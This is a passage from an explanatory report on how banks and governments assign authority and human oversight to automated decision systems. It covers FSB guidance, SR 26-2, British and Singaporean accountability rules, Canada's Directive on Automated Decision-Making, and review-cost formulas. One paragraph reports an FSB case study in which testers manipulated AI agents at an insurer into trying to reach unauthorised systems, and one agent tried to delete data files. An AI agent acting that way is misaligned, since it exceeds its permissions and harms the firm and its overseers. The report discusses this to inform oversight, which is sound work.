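The reply to the officials is that a manager who sees no cases can't answer for them. Under the FSB's draft, oversight is meaningful when people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. That is a useful test for managers, although the draft doesn't apply it to them in particular.

A senior manager normally has the authority, but her ability is more doubtful because she knows the system mainly through reports. Those reports can't show how many declined applicants would have repaid, and the team that runs the model probably writes them. The rubber-stamping that Aghion and Tirole describe can then happen one level up, with the manager approving whatever her own team proposes. She may also lack the incentive to question the system. If her bonus depends on the cost per application, she has little reason to look for wrongful declines.

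She could read 100 of the month's 3,000 automatic declines herself, which would take about 28 hours at 17 minutes each. If 2 per cent of the declines are wrong, and she recognises every wrong one she reads, she has about an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one in the sample. If only three of the 3,000 are wrong, she will find none in about nine months out of ten, and nobody will notice the errors unless the applicants complain.

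Making a manager accountable therefore works well for faults that recur across many cases but poorly for an unusual applicant, who needs someone willing to review her case. So the FSB's sixth form, contestability, matters even where the manager does the job well. An institution also can't substitute a manager where the law reserves an act for someone else. A California insurer that names an executive to answer for its claims software still needs a clinician to make each medical-necessity denial.

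### What changed in the FSB's final report

The FSB took comments on its draft until 22 July and published the final report on 15 October 2026. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters story, describes three changes concerning AI agents. The FSB now says more intensive human oversight is critical in higher-risk uses. It recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. It has also dropped its advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees".

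The first two changes are smaller than they sound. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the final version links the intensity of oversight to a use's materiality and risk, and to the AI's autonomy, complexity and explainability. The draft named the same five factors. It also listed checkpoints at which an agent would need human approval, for high-risk actions or for steps outside its original scope. But those checkpoints were one item in a long list of steps that institutions "take", so a bank could read them as options to choose from. The final report recommends approval triggers more plainly.

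This also qualifies the position the officials took in May, because a manager with overall responsibility is not enough for any action that needs a person's approval before it takes effect. But the firm still decides which actions need that approval. A lender that rates small personal loans as low-risk, because no single loan could hurt the lender much, could follow the advice without ever having a person review any of these loans.

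The third change bears most directly on what it means to be accountable for an agent. The June draft suggested that an institution should adapt its human resources controls to agents as they spread, "in a way that treats them as synthetic employees". The idea has some appeal because banks already know how to give a new employee an identity, access to certain systems and a spending limit, and to take all three away when the employee leaves.

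But a manager can answer for staff she doesn't watch partly because they have their own reasons to behave. A clerk may question a strange instruction and can go to prison for emptying an account, but an AI agent offers neither protection. The final report warns that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change if it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A manager may therefore end up answering for an agent rather different from the one she approved.

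One of the FSB's case studies shows that an agent can go far beyond its job. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that, during tests at a large life insurer, people could manipulate AI agents into trying to reach unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. The insurer would probably not have found this from a monthly report on how many cases the agents had completed.

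A manager also needs to know which actions the agent took. In its response to the draft, JPMorgan Chase asked for ways to distinguish an agent's actions from those of people and traditional software, and called this the foundation for other preventive controls. Without that distinction, a bank investigating a wrong payment might find only that someone with valid credentials had sent it. The draft had already suggested giving each agent its own documented identifier, recording the reasoning at each decision point and the tools the agent used, and looking into cases where people approve everything an agent recommends.

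The draft adds that institutions and individuals still "retain ultimate accountability" when machines do most of the monitoring. This is clearer about who is to blame than about what they should have done. The FSB's 12 practices are voluntary in both versions, so the practical consequences depend on national supervisors.

### The American guidance on models

From 2011, the main supervisory document on bank models in the United States was a letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known at the Federal Reserve as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve expects the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

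SR 26-2 covers how a bank governs a model rather than how it reviews individual outputs. It describes a cycle in which the bank tests the model before use, has suitable people validate it, compares its outputs with actual outcomes and keeps monitoring it. The central element is "effective challenge", a critical analysis by experts who know enough to find faults, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing to get changes made. This partly answers the objection that an accountable manager depends on her own team's reports, since she also hears from people who didn't build the model.

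The guidance recommends clear accountability, with named people responsible for each key activity, such as development, validation and monitoring. It does not call for one person to answer for everything. A bank could assign all of these activities properly and still have nobody responsible for whether the declined applicants should have got loans. The definition of model risk doesn't help, because wrongly declining an applicant costs the bank very little, and the definition refers to "adverse financial consequences", with losses to the bank and errors in its financial reports among the examples.

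Another gap is that the guidance's definition of a model excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The hypothetical lender's scoring model would qualify, but a rule that declines anyone who hasn't uploaded payslips within ten days probably would not. A bank that ran a system of fixed if-then rules like Michigan's MiDAS could reasonably conclude that the guidance didn't cover it.

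Generative and agentic AI are also out of scope. The agencies call them "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to cover them with their general risk management. Leaving them out can be defended, since advice on agents written in April 2026 might be wrong by the following spring, but it is odd if guidance should concentrate on the newest risks. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, objects that bankers must now sort out many of these concerns themselves. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, promised a request for information "in the near future" on how banks use AI, including agents. A request for information gathers views and imposes no duties, so it will not give banks a new standard to follow.

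The guidance is also unusually explicit that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for noncompliance alone. The agencies can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. In effect, an American bank has considerable freedom over how it governs a model, but much less over what the model may do to customers.

### Named managers in Britain and Singapore

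Britain puts more weight on individual accountability. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later spread to most financial firms, each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can take action against her personally, but it must show that she failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. She is therefore accountable for how she managed the process behind a decision rather than for every bad outcome.

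No senior manager role exists specifically for AI. The FCA said in 2024 that a firm's use of AI is the responsibility of whoever manages the relevant business area, and that in larger firms the heads of operations and risk will often be involved too. This avoids creating an "AI manager" whom colleagues can blame for their own systems. It can also leave three executives sharing responsibility for one credit model, each assuming that another is monitoring the cut-off score.

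The regime's best illustration so far is a computer migration that did not involve AI. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customer records to a new platform, and the move locked many customers out of their accounts. The bank relied on an IT supplier owned by its parent company. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had failed to make sure the bank got enough assurance that the supplier was ready. It did not expect him to have checked customers' accounts one by one. The same approach seems fair for a credit system. The accountable manager should know what her staff tested, what the supplier confirmed and whether that confirmation was reliable.

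What counts as a reasonable step with AI is much less settled. Suppose the lender's supplier refreshes the model and the lender declines 400 more applicants than usual in a month. A manager who had required a comparison of old and new outcomes before each refresh would have a good defence, unlike one who had never asked about refreshes. Many managers will fall between the two, having asked for a comparison but received one they couldn't interpret. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects senior managers to have about AI. The same month, the FCA opened a review of AI in retail finance, led by Sheldon Mills, which covers more autonomous systems and how regulators may need to adapt to them.

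Singapore reaches a similar position through guidelines. Principles that the Monetary Authority of Singapore published in 2018 ask firms to have an "appropriate internal authority" approve the use of AI in decisions, but not each decision. They also ask firms to let customers appeal and request a review. Separate guidelines, in effect since 2021, ask firms to identify the senior managers responsible for their core functions. In November 2025 the authority proposed guidelines on AI risk, under which boards and senior managers would oversee AI and firms would keep an inventory of their systems. Firms would rate each system by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. Rating reliance is helpful because a simple model that settles thousands of cases would score low on complexity but high on reliance.

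Breaching a Singaporean guideline is not an offence, but how well a firm observes guidelines can affect the authority's risk assessment of the firm. This gives the guidelines more force than SR 26-2, at least on paper, but less than the British regime, where regulators can fine managers personally.

### Duties that stay with the institution

Supervisors can disagree about accountable managers because the main duties to customers don't depend on who made the decision. American credit law is the clearest example. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or that the refusal followed its internal policy.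 The regulation makes no exception for models that are hard to explain.

So if the hypothetical lender operated in the United States and declined an applicant who scored 570, it would have to name the factors that lowered her score, such as high card balances or a short time in her job. It could not simply cite its cut-off of 580. The lender would have the same duty whether the decline was automatic, signed off by a person or decided by an underwriter.

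To give accurate reasons for a refusal, a lender still needs to know who had real authority over the case. The official commentary on Regulation B covers lenders that combine a score with human judgement, and it requires the reasons to come from the stage the applicant failed. If the score led to the refusal, the reasons must be factors that the model scored. If the application passed that stage and an underwriter then refused it, they must be factors she actually reviewed. When an underwriter accepts a suggested refusal without opening the file, a notice that cites bank statements nobody read would be false. The lender may be unable to tell when this has happened, because its records may show only that an underwriter clicked "decline".

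Using a supplier does not transfer these duties either. Joint guidance from the American bank regulators in 2023 states that using a third party does not reduce a bank's responsibility to operate safely and obey the law. SR 26-2 recommends that a bank understand a supplier's model design, have someone validate the model and monitor its performance, even if the supplier withholds its code, data or methods as proprietary. A contract can make the supplier pay for its errors, as the maker of the retinal screening system agreed to do, but the customer can still hold the bank to its own obligations.

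Firms often understand the systems they buy much less well than the ones they build, so the company responsible for a system may not be the one that understands it. The FSB's draft suggests that buyers ask, before signing, whether the supplier designed the system so that the buyer's staff can oversee it, and how much human oversight the supplier will provide when it updates the model. A small lender may have no power to insist on good answers. If the few available suppliers all refuse to say, it must either buy a system it can't inspect or go without one.

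### The moral crumple zone

People can also be held accountable for failures they had very little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 paper of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation that built it.

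One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, but the operators believed it had closed because of a control room light, which showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Accounts of the accident often stressed the operators' mistakes. Another example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude in confusing conditions. The pilots made serious errors, but she argues that years of automation had left crews with less practice at flying by hand.

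An underwriter who sees only difficult files, with a suggested outcome and eight minutes for each, is in a comparable position. If she accepts a bad suggestion, the record shows her name beside the decision but not who set the size of the queue. Given the experiments on reviewers, it is predictable that she will miss some errors, so disciplining her for one of them would mostly punish her for working conditions the lender set.

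The bank staff in Lee and colleagues' 2026 study were in a milder version of this position, because they had to explain automated refusals they had not made. Customers held them to account, rather than courts or regulators, so they fit Elish's idea only loosely. Their position is bad for an accountable manager as well as for the customer, because they could tell her about the cases her reports leave out if the bank used them for more than delivering bad news.

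Senior managers can become crumple zones too, even though they are well paid and have real power over most of what goes wrong. Suppose a named executive is formally responsible for a system, but the supplier decides when to update the model, another department sets the cut-off, and the board refuses her request for people to re-read a sample of declined files. If the regulator then asks her to account for 400 wrongful refusals, she has to answer for a system she hardly controlled. The British test of reasonable steps gives her some protection, because she can show that she asked for the check, but it doesn't help the 400 applicants.

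A bank can check whether an accountable manager has enough authority before anything goes wrong by asking her what she could change this week without anyone else's permission. If she can stop the model, send its cases to underwriters and pay for the extra hours, she can reasonably be held accountable for it. If she can only write to the supplier, the bank has made her responsible for a model she has no authority over.

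## How can an institution set the authority of each system deliberately?

If a bank decides who controls what before a model goes live, it is less likely to hold someone responsible for a model she can't change. This requires a written entry for each kind of decision, showing how much authority the system has, who is responsible for it and who may change it. The bank has to list its decisions before it can rate them, and establish who has authority now before it can reassign it.

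### Finding the decisions and who makes them

Banks often keep an inventory of their models, but authority should be set for each decision rather than each model. The hypothetical lender's inventory has one line for its credit model, even though the model approves, declines and refers applications, which are separate decisions with quite different consequences. The inventory has no line for the rule that declines anyone who hasn't uploaded payslips within ten days, because that rule uses a timer rather than a model.

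The list is easier to build from the customer's end. The lender could collect every letter, account status and payment that its systems can produce, then ask what has to happen for a customer to receive each one. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is similarly broad about what federal departments should look for. It covers fixed rules as well as AI, and includes software that contributes to a decision at any point, even by summarising a file for an officer. Each entry in the lender's list should be narrow enough for a manager to assess, such as "decline a new customer's application for an unsecured loan under £5,000" rather than "credit".

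Next, the institution has to trace each decision to the step that settles it. A reviewer could take 50 closed cases and work backwards from each outcome to the last point at which it could have changed. If an underwriter was involved at that point, the reviewer needs to know which files the underwriter opened and how much time she had. If the logs show only software at that point, the system settled the case, even if the policy document describes it differently.

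The trace should also include the people who set the system's objective. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual chain of authority in a company. The board sets a strategy, managers turn it into rules, and front-line staff apply the rules and use their discretion in cases the rules don't cover. When AI takes over the front-line work, developers encode the managers' objectives and the system derives its own rules from data. A loan officer can interpret "lend to people who will repay" sensibly, but a developer has to turn it into an exact target, such as no missed payment in 12 months. The trace should include whoever chose the 12 months, even if that person has never seen an application.

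### Rating each decision

Five criteria cover most of what should determine a system's authority:

| Criterion | Question | What favours a person deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Materiality | How much harm could a wrong decision do, and to whom? | A customer could lose a home, savings or treatment |
| Reversibility | Can the institution undo the decision, and how soon? | The harm outlasts the correction |
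| Verifiability | Can someone independent find out whether the decision was right? | Errors leave no trace |
| Scope | How many cases does the authority cover, and how varied are they? | The cases vary more than the system's data |
| Missing facts | Does the right answer depend on something the system can't see? | Someone could find out by asking |

Verifiability is the least familiar of these, and it has two parts. The institution may need to know whether a decision turned out well, and it may need to show how the system reached it. Han concentrates on how the system reached it and defines a "verifiability gap" for each decision, which in simplified form is

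G = max(0, R − V),

where R is the verification that the system's authority demands and V is what the institution can provide from the evidence it kept. R rises with the system's level of authority. Neither quantity has a natural unit, which makes the formula more useful as a reminder than as a calculation. If the lender keeps each score but overwrites the applicant's data, it can't reconstruct a refusal six months later, and it should give the system less authority or keep better records.

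The lender also has to check that decisions vary with applicants' circumstances, not only that they can be repeated. Han found that, in real credit applications, a system can reproduce its decisions perfectly even when it no longer distinguishes between cases. For example, a model that declined everyone would give the same result on every re-run.

It seems safer to let the worst of the five ratings limit a system's authority than to add the ratings together, because a total can hide a single serious problem. For example, a small transfer to a fraudster scores low on materiality and may be easy to identify afterwards, but the customer may never get the money back. Using the worst rating creates more work for people, since one bad rating is enough to require their involvement.

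### Assigning a level and writing it down

Legal limits come first, because no rating can authorize software to do what only a clinician may legally do. Within those limits, the institution can choose the highest of the four levels (assist, recommend, act with approval, act autonomously) that none of the five ratings rules out. If it doesn't have enough staff for that level, it can hire people or offer the product to fewer customers, but it shouldn't keep the level's label while giving reviewers only two minutes per file.

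Each entry then needs an accountable owner who can stop the system without asking anyone. It also needs approval triggers, which are conditions that make a case wait for a person when the system would normally settle it. The FSB now recommends such triggers for AI agents, but organisations used them long before AI. *The Authority Resolution Framework* cites the example of a treasurer who may pay invoices but needs a department head's consent above $500. A trigger must be something the software can detect, such as an amount or a conflict between two records. "Unusual circumstances" works only if someone has defined what counts as unusual.

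Triggers also take up reviewers' time. If new triggers sent the lender's three underwriters another 300 files a month, the average time they could spend on each referral would fall from about 17 minutes to 14.

The entry should also name who may change the cut-off, the prompts, the tools and the supplier. If the system is made of several agents, it should also name who may change how they are arranged. Han calls this arrangement a "hidden policy layer", because changing which agents act, in what order and with what information can change a financial outcome even when the underlying model stays the same. A developer may see such a change as purely technical and not realise that it changes credit policy.

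Finally, someone other than the owner approves the entry, dates it and gives it an expiry date. Han argues that an institution should renew a system's authority whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the retained evidence materially changes, and not only on a fixed schedule. An expiry date is still a useful backstop because people may not notice a change.

What happens at expiry matters more than the date. If the system keeps running, managers will learn to ignore the deadline, but if it stops, three underwriters suddenly have 8,500 more files a month. A workable rule might be for the lender to stop taking new applications for that type of loan, after giving the owner and the board several months' warning. Staggering the dates also helps, since 24 decisions that expire yearly then need only two reviews a month.

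### Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making

Canada's federal government has used a procedure of this kind since 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to assess a system before using it on real clients, and the result determines how involved a person must be in its decisions. The directive applies to about 97 institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency. It covers systems built or bought since April 2020 and older ones that a department significantly modifies.

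The directive still applies when an officer makes the final decision, because it covers partial automation too. But the scope guide excludes software that applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18, without judgement. A system like Michigan's MiDAS would probably be covered despite its fixed rules, because deciding whether someone intended to deceive an agency requires judgement.

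The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that places a system in one of four levels based on its risk score, expressed as a percentage. As of May 2026, it has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce risk, worth up to 77. The table combines the score band for each level with the directive's requirements as they stood before a June 2025 amendment.

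| Level | Score | Likely effect on people | Who may decide | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; brief and reversible | The system | None |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | The system | None |
| III | 51–75% | High; ongoing and hard to reverse | A person makes the final decision | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible | A person makes the final decision | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

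The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft amendment, kept the rule that a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV. It would also have required a senior official's approval at levels I and II and a record of every human override. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the final amendment strengthened senior accountability and monitoring. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) still describes a human final decision as mandatory at levels III and IV.

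Because the questionnaire adds points together, it can underrate a serious decision. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points, questions about impact on people up to 52, and the type of decision up to 8. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and type of decision would score 60 out of 169, or 36 per cent. It would need about 26 more points from the questions about the project, software and data to reach level III. Most systems with such severe effects would probably get them, but a simple one that used little data might not.

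Measures to reduce risk can also lower a system's level. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the available points for such measures, the tool deducts 15 per cent from the system's risk score. This moves a system with 99 points from 59 to 50 per cent, and so from level III to level II. Better consultation, privacy protection and record-keeping can therefore remove the requirement for a person to decide. That may be reasonable where the measures make wrong decisions less likely, but protecting applicants' privacy doesn't make decisions about them more accurate.

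### Compliance in Canada

Early compliance was poor. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* repeated a Globe and Mail report that departments had submitted only one assessment, from the Treasury Board itself, and that National Defence had failed to carry one out. The Conversation's *The federal government’s proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* later counted 18 published assessments. About 97 institutions were covered, so at least 79 had published none, though some may have had no system that needed one.

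Much of the published record comes from the immigration department, IRCC. Its systems account for nearly half of the assessments, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. In *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question, IRCC reported that nobody had found it in breach of the directive and that it had a perfect score for compliance in a government management review, but this is the department's own account. The number of assessments also means little unless we know how many systems should have had one, and it can't show whether officers at level III really decide or only approve what they see.

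Regular reviews have helped the Canadian government correct the directive. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* found that departments didn't have to release their peer reviews, in which outside experts examine a system, and that the rules were unclear about when to publish impact assessments. An amendment in April 2023 required departments to publish both before launching a system. The assessments may also have improved. The World Privacy Forum reports that IT departments often wrote the early ones, and that the results were better once lawyers and specialists in the relevant service took part.

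It is too early to judge the 2025 amendment, since *SCITUS* (2026) gives 24 June 2026 as the compliance deadline for existing systems. Published evidence so far mostly concerns paperwork. It is still unknown whether people affected by level III decisions get better outcomes than they would have at level II.

### Recent proposals

Sisodia's "decision delegation matrix" reduces the rating to two questions: how serious and irreversible a decision is, and how well someone can verify it independently. People make serious decisions that are hard to verify. AI may prepare serious decisions that are easy to verify, but a person signs them off. When a minor decision is hard to verify, staff check the output before using it. When it is easy to verify, the system may act within limits.

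The matrix is simple enough to use in a meeting, and it is useful for small loans. A bank can easily verify approvals by seeing whether borrowers repay, but refusals are hard to verify, so under the matrix, staff would check refusals even though the sums are small. However, the matrix puts seriousness and irreversibility on one axis, which leaves no obvious place for a serious decision that is easy to reverse. For example, a bank can lift an account freeze with a click, but a three-day freeze can make a family miss its rent.

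ARIA, the design that de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose for banks, separates what an agent can do from what it is authorized to do, and makes that authority revocable. It also sets limits on the combined results of all the agents, such as the largest acceptable gap in approval rates between groups. An agent can gain autonomy by complying with the rules and loses it by breaking one. Automatic reductions seem sensible, but automatic increases are risky because they could repeat the lender's own history, in which a manager exempted one group of files after another after seeing good results. A bank could reduce authority automatically but require a signature to increase it.

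*The Authority Resolution Framework* describes each grant of authority in six parts. For the lender, the first five might be the credit model (actor), declining (action), an application (object), unsecured loans under £5,000 (context) and the credit policy that allows it (justification). The sixth is a score for how far actual practice differs from the documents. The framework also treats control over an agent's objectives and permissions as authority that needs its own entry, so the lender's records would list the analyst who can move the cut-off from 580 to 600 as well as the model.

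| Approach | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Canada's directive | In use since 2019; evidence on compliance, little on outcomes |
| Sisodia's matrix | A synthesis of other people's research, with no test of its own |
| ARIA | Two simulations; no test in a working bank |
| *The Authority Resolution Framework* | A design; its author plans a pilot but has not run it |
| Han's renewal rule | Four studies of how institutions lose evidence, which do not test whether the rule improves decisions |

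The simulations and Han's studies are evidence of a problem, but much weaker evidence that any of these designs would solve it. A lender choosing among the designs is relying mostly on argument and should expect to adjust its ratings once it has results.

### Four decisions at the hypothetical lender

Suppose the lender also offers current accounts, and that the law in its country allows all the automation below. It might set the authority for four decisions like this:

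| Decision | System's authority | When a person must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Flag missing documents | Act autonomously | The software can't read a document |
| Approve a loan of up to £2,000 | Act autonomously | The customer would owe the lender over £5,000 in total, or two records of her income conflict |
| Decline a loan | Recommend | Always, unless the applicant fails a fixed eligibility rule |
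| Freeze an account | Act autonomously for one working day, then recommend | The freeze would last longer than a day |

Flagging a missing payslip does little harm, and the applicant can correct a mistake by uploading the document again. Canada's scope guide excludes a similar task, checking that all mandatory fields are filled in. But the low rating applies only to the flag. Closing the application after ten days is a refusal, so it needs its own entry and the same protection as any other refusal.

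Approving small loans can hurt borrowers who can't afford the repayments, but the lender will learn about many of its mistakes within months. A £2,000 limit restricts the harm from each mistake. The triggers identify customers who might not be able to afford another small loan, or whose income might become clearer after a phone call. The lender can easily cancel an offer before paying out, so a short delay before payment would make this authority safer.

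Declines get a stricter level than approvals because wrong refusals are hard to detect and because the applicant may be the only one who knows the missing facts. "Recommend" suits declines better than "act with approval" because under "recommend" the underwriter has to write the decision herself.

Fixed eligibility rules are an exception. If an applicant is under 18, a conversation won't change the answer, though the lender should tell her which fact it relied on in case it has the wrong date of birth. If 1,800 of the 3,000 automatic declines are of this kind, the other 1,200 would go to underwriters, along with the existing 1,500 referrals. At 17 minutes per case, the lender would need six underwriters instead of three, and the extra reviews would cost about £13,600 a month.

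The £13,600 is worth spending only if the underwriters can contact applicants. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment, loan specialists who had no information beyond the model's were less accurate than the model. If the lender won't let its staff contact applicants, it would do better to spend the money on appeals and on re-examining a sample of refusals.

Freezing an account is the hardest of the four to classify, because waiting and acting can both do serious harm. A thief can empty an account while an analyst opens the file, so the system needs to act at once. But the longer a freeze lasts, the more likely a genuine customer is to be unable to buy food or pay a bill, and it may take a conversation to find out that she made the strange payment herself. The institution can deal with both problems by letting the system freeze the account for a day, after which the freeze ends unless an analyst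 extends it.

If the system froze 200 accounts a month and each took 20 minutes to review, the reviews would take 67 hours, about half of one analyst's time. When the analysts fall behind, the lender bears the risk that a thief gets through. If freezes continued by default, a backlog would keep innocent customers locked out of their accounts, and the lender would have less reason to clear it.

### Do tiers invite firms to classify downwards?

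A manager who rates the risk of her own system has a reason to rate it low. Caetano and colleagues found in discussions with risk and compliance staff that organisations have incentives to underestimate or under-report risk when the assessment leaves room for discretion. At the lender, rating those 1,200 declines as minor would save about £163,000 a year. If a supervisor had a one-in-ten chance each year of catching the false rating, the fine would have to exceed £1.6 million to make it unprofitable.

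Some features of the Canadian system make this easier. The instructions tell staff who don't know the answer to a question to choose the lowest-scoring option, so a department that has investigated less can get a lower level. Projects at level I need no peer review, according to the Government of Canada (2025). If a department rates a system level I when it belongs at level III, an expert who might notice the error never examines it. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), which examines Canada's public register of AI systems, notes that how well impact assessments work depends on institutional incentives and on how departments carry them out.

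An institution can reduce the temptation to rate decisions too low by assigning the rating to someone whose budget doesn't depend on it. Unknown answers should score high until someone finds out. Anyone could raise a rating, but lowering one would need a second signature from outside the business unit. The institution should also fully review a random sample of the lowest-rated decisions, which would otherwise not get a full review. Later evidence can also reveal bad ratings. If customers win 30 per cent of their appeals against a decision rated as minor, the institution should reconsider the rating.

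Abolishing tiers would not solve the problem. Without tiers, a lender would need 20 underwriters to give every application a full review, so it would probably adopt a light standard for everything. A tier system at least requires a manager to put in writing that a decision is minor, and other people can challenge her.

### Can small delegations add up to a large one?

A limit on each case doesn't limit the total. If the lender's system approves 5,500 loans a month at up to £2,000 each, it can lend up to £11 million a month without anyone looking at an application. A bank would be unlikely to give a new employee that much authority just because each loan was small. Every entry should therefore also have a limit on the total, set low enough that a fault can't do serious damage before someone notices.

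Linked decisions are harder to control. Suppose the lender's system wrongly freezes a customer's account for a day. Her loan repayment fails, another system records a missed payment, and the credit model lowers her score. When she applies for a loan a month later, the model recommends refusing it, and the underwriter sees a real missed payment in the file. Each system has stayed within its authority, but together their decisions have led to her losing a loan over a one-day freeze.

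The lender needs to review only the pairs in which one decision supplies information to the other, which it can already identify from its pipeline traces. Reviewing every pair would be impractical, since 30 decisions make 435 pairs. Before approving a new delegation, the lender can ask how a wrong output would affect later decisions. For the freeze, a simple remedy is not to count failed payments against the customer when the lender's own freeze caused them to fail.

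The lender could also have a person review a customer's whole file after two adverse automated outcomes within three months, even if different systems produced them. This would catch some combinations of outcomes that nobody anticipated. It would miss groups of customers who each suffer only one adverse outcome, such as people with short credit histories who are all slightly less likely to get a loan. To find those groups, the lender needs limits on results across the whole portfolio, as ARIA proposes, and an owner with authority over every system that contributes to those results.

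## How is the chosen allocation enforced and revised in operation?

A lender that lets a system settle some applications and refer others to staff needs a rule for telling them apart, and software that applies the rule to every case. It also needs to find out when the rule has stopped working, which is difficult because nobody looks at the cases the system settles on its own.

### When a review is worth its cost

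Let e be the chance that the system is wrong about a case, L the cost of an error and k the cost of a review. Reviewers correct a share c of the wrong outcomes they see and spoil a share n of the right ones. Review pays when

L(ec − (1 − e)n) > k.

The bracket is the earlier comparison between errors corrected and errors created, and L turns it into money. If an error costs $2,000 and a review costs $40, the review must lower the chance of an error by more than two percentage points:

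| Errors that reviewers catch (c) | Right outcomes they spoil (n) | Refer when the chance of error (e) exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 0% | 10% |
| 80% | 2% | About 4.9% |

The second row shows that reviewers who miss errors should get fewer cases, not more, until they improve. If reviewers turn just 2 per cent of right outcomes into wrong ones, the break-even point nearly doubles.

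In the earlier example, the hypothetical lender's underwriters correct 40 wrong suggestions a month and make 20 right ones wrong. The lender pays about £16,500 for 20 fewer errors, so review is worthwhile if the average error costs more than £825. A bad loan costs £5,000, but a wrongful decline might cost the lender only £300 in lost profit. Reviewing declines looks like a waste of money if L counts only the lender's loss, so L should also include the customer's.

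Using an average for e can also hide unfairness between groups. Suppose the system is wrong about 1.5 per cent of 9,000 applicants with long credit histories and 6.5 per cent of 1,000 with short ones. The average is 2 per cent, so a lender with a threshold of 2.5 per cent would refer nobody for review, although review would be worthwhile for the smaller group. Estimating e separately for each group solves this, but the smaller group may still get no review if reviewers are worse at catching errors about its members. If they catch only 20 per cent of those errors, the threshold for that group rises to 10 per cent, which is above its error rate. The lender should then train its reviewers or give them better information, rather than leave these applicants to the system because reviewers miss most of its errors.

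### Estimating the chance of error

The rule works only if e is calibrated, meaning that about 3 in 100 cases with an estimated 3 per cent chance of error are wrong. If a model estimates 1 per cent when the true figure is 5 per cent, its cases fall below the threshold and never reach a reviewer who might notice the errors.

One rough measure of a language model's confidence is how often its answers agree when it is asked the same question several times. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) points out that agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer, so its system learns from human reviews how accurate the model is at each level of agreement. The system gets this feedback only for cases it refers. If the model is right 80 per cent of the time at some level, there is a 33 per cent chance that the first five reviews all find it right. A system that treated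 this record as the model's true accuracy would stop referring such cases and so get no more reviews to correct the estimate. The proposed system instead uses a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, which leads it to refer more cases until it has enough evidence.

Blocked payments present a similar problem. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, records whether every payment was fraudulent, including those the bank blocks. A real bank can't observe this, because a blocked payment never goes through and so has no outcome. Likewise, the hypothetical lender can't observe whether declined applicants would have repaid. It could lend small sums to a random few who scored just below 580, but some of them would end up with debts they couldn't afford. Having underwriters investigate a random sample of declines is safer, but it gives the lender only their opinion of whether those applicants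 would have repaid.

### Learning to defer

Computer scientists have developed a more flexible version of the referral rule, called learning to defer. The system compares its chance of being right about a case with the chance that a person would be. Suppose it estimates an 80 per cent chance of being right about each of two applicants, one self-employed and one salaried. If underwriters get 85 per cent of self-employed cases right but only 75 per cent of salaried ones, the system refers the first applicant and decides the second itself. A fixed confidence threshold would treat them alike. When review costs nothing and all errors are equally bad, learning to defer gives the same answer as the formula above.

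The basic method assumes that a reviewer's accuracy stays the same all day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.74 per cent of the healthy cases in the early morning and 71.70 per cent in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks a reviewer's recent results and sends her fewer cases when she is doing badly. It was consistently more accurate than the standard method in tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, though the reviewers were simulated. A lender would struggle to copy it because loan outcomes take months to arrive, long after an underwriter has recovered from a bad morning, so scheduling breaks would be simpler.

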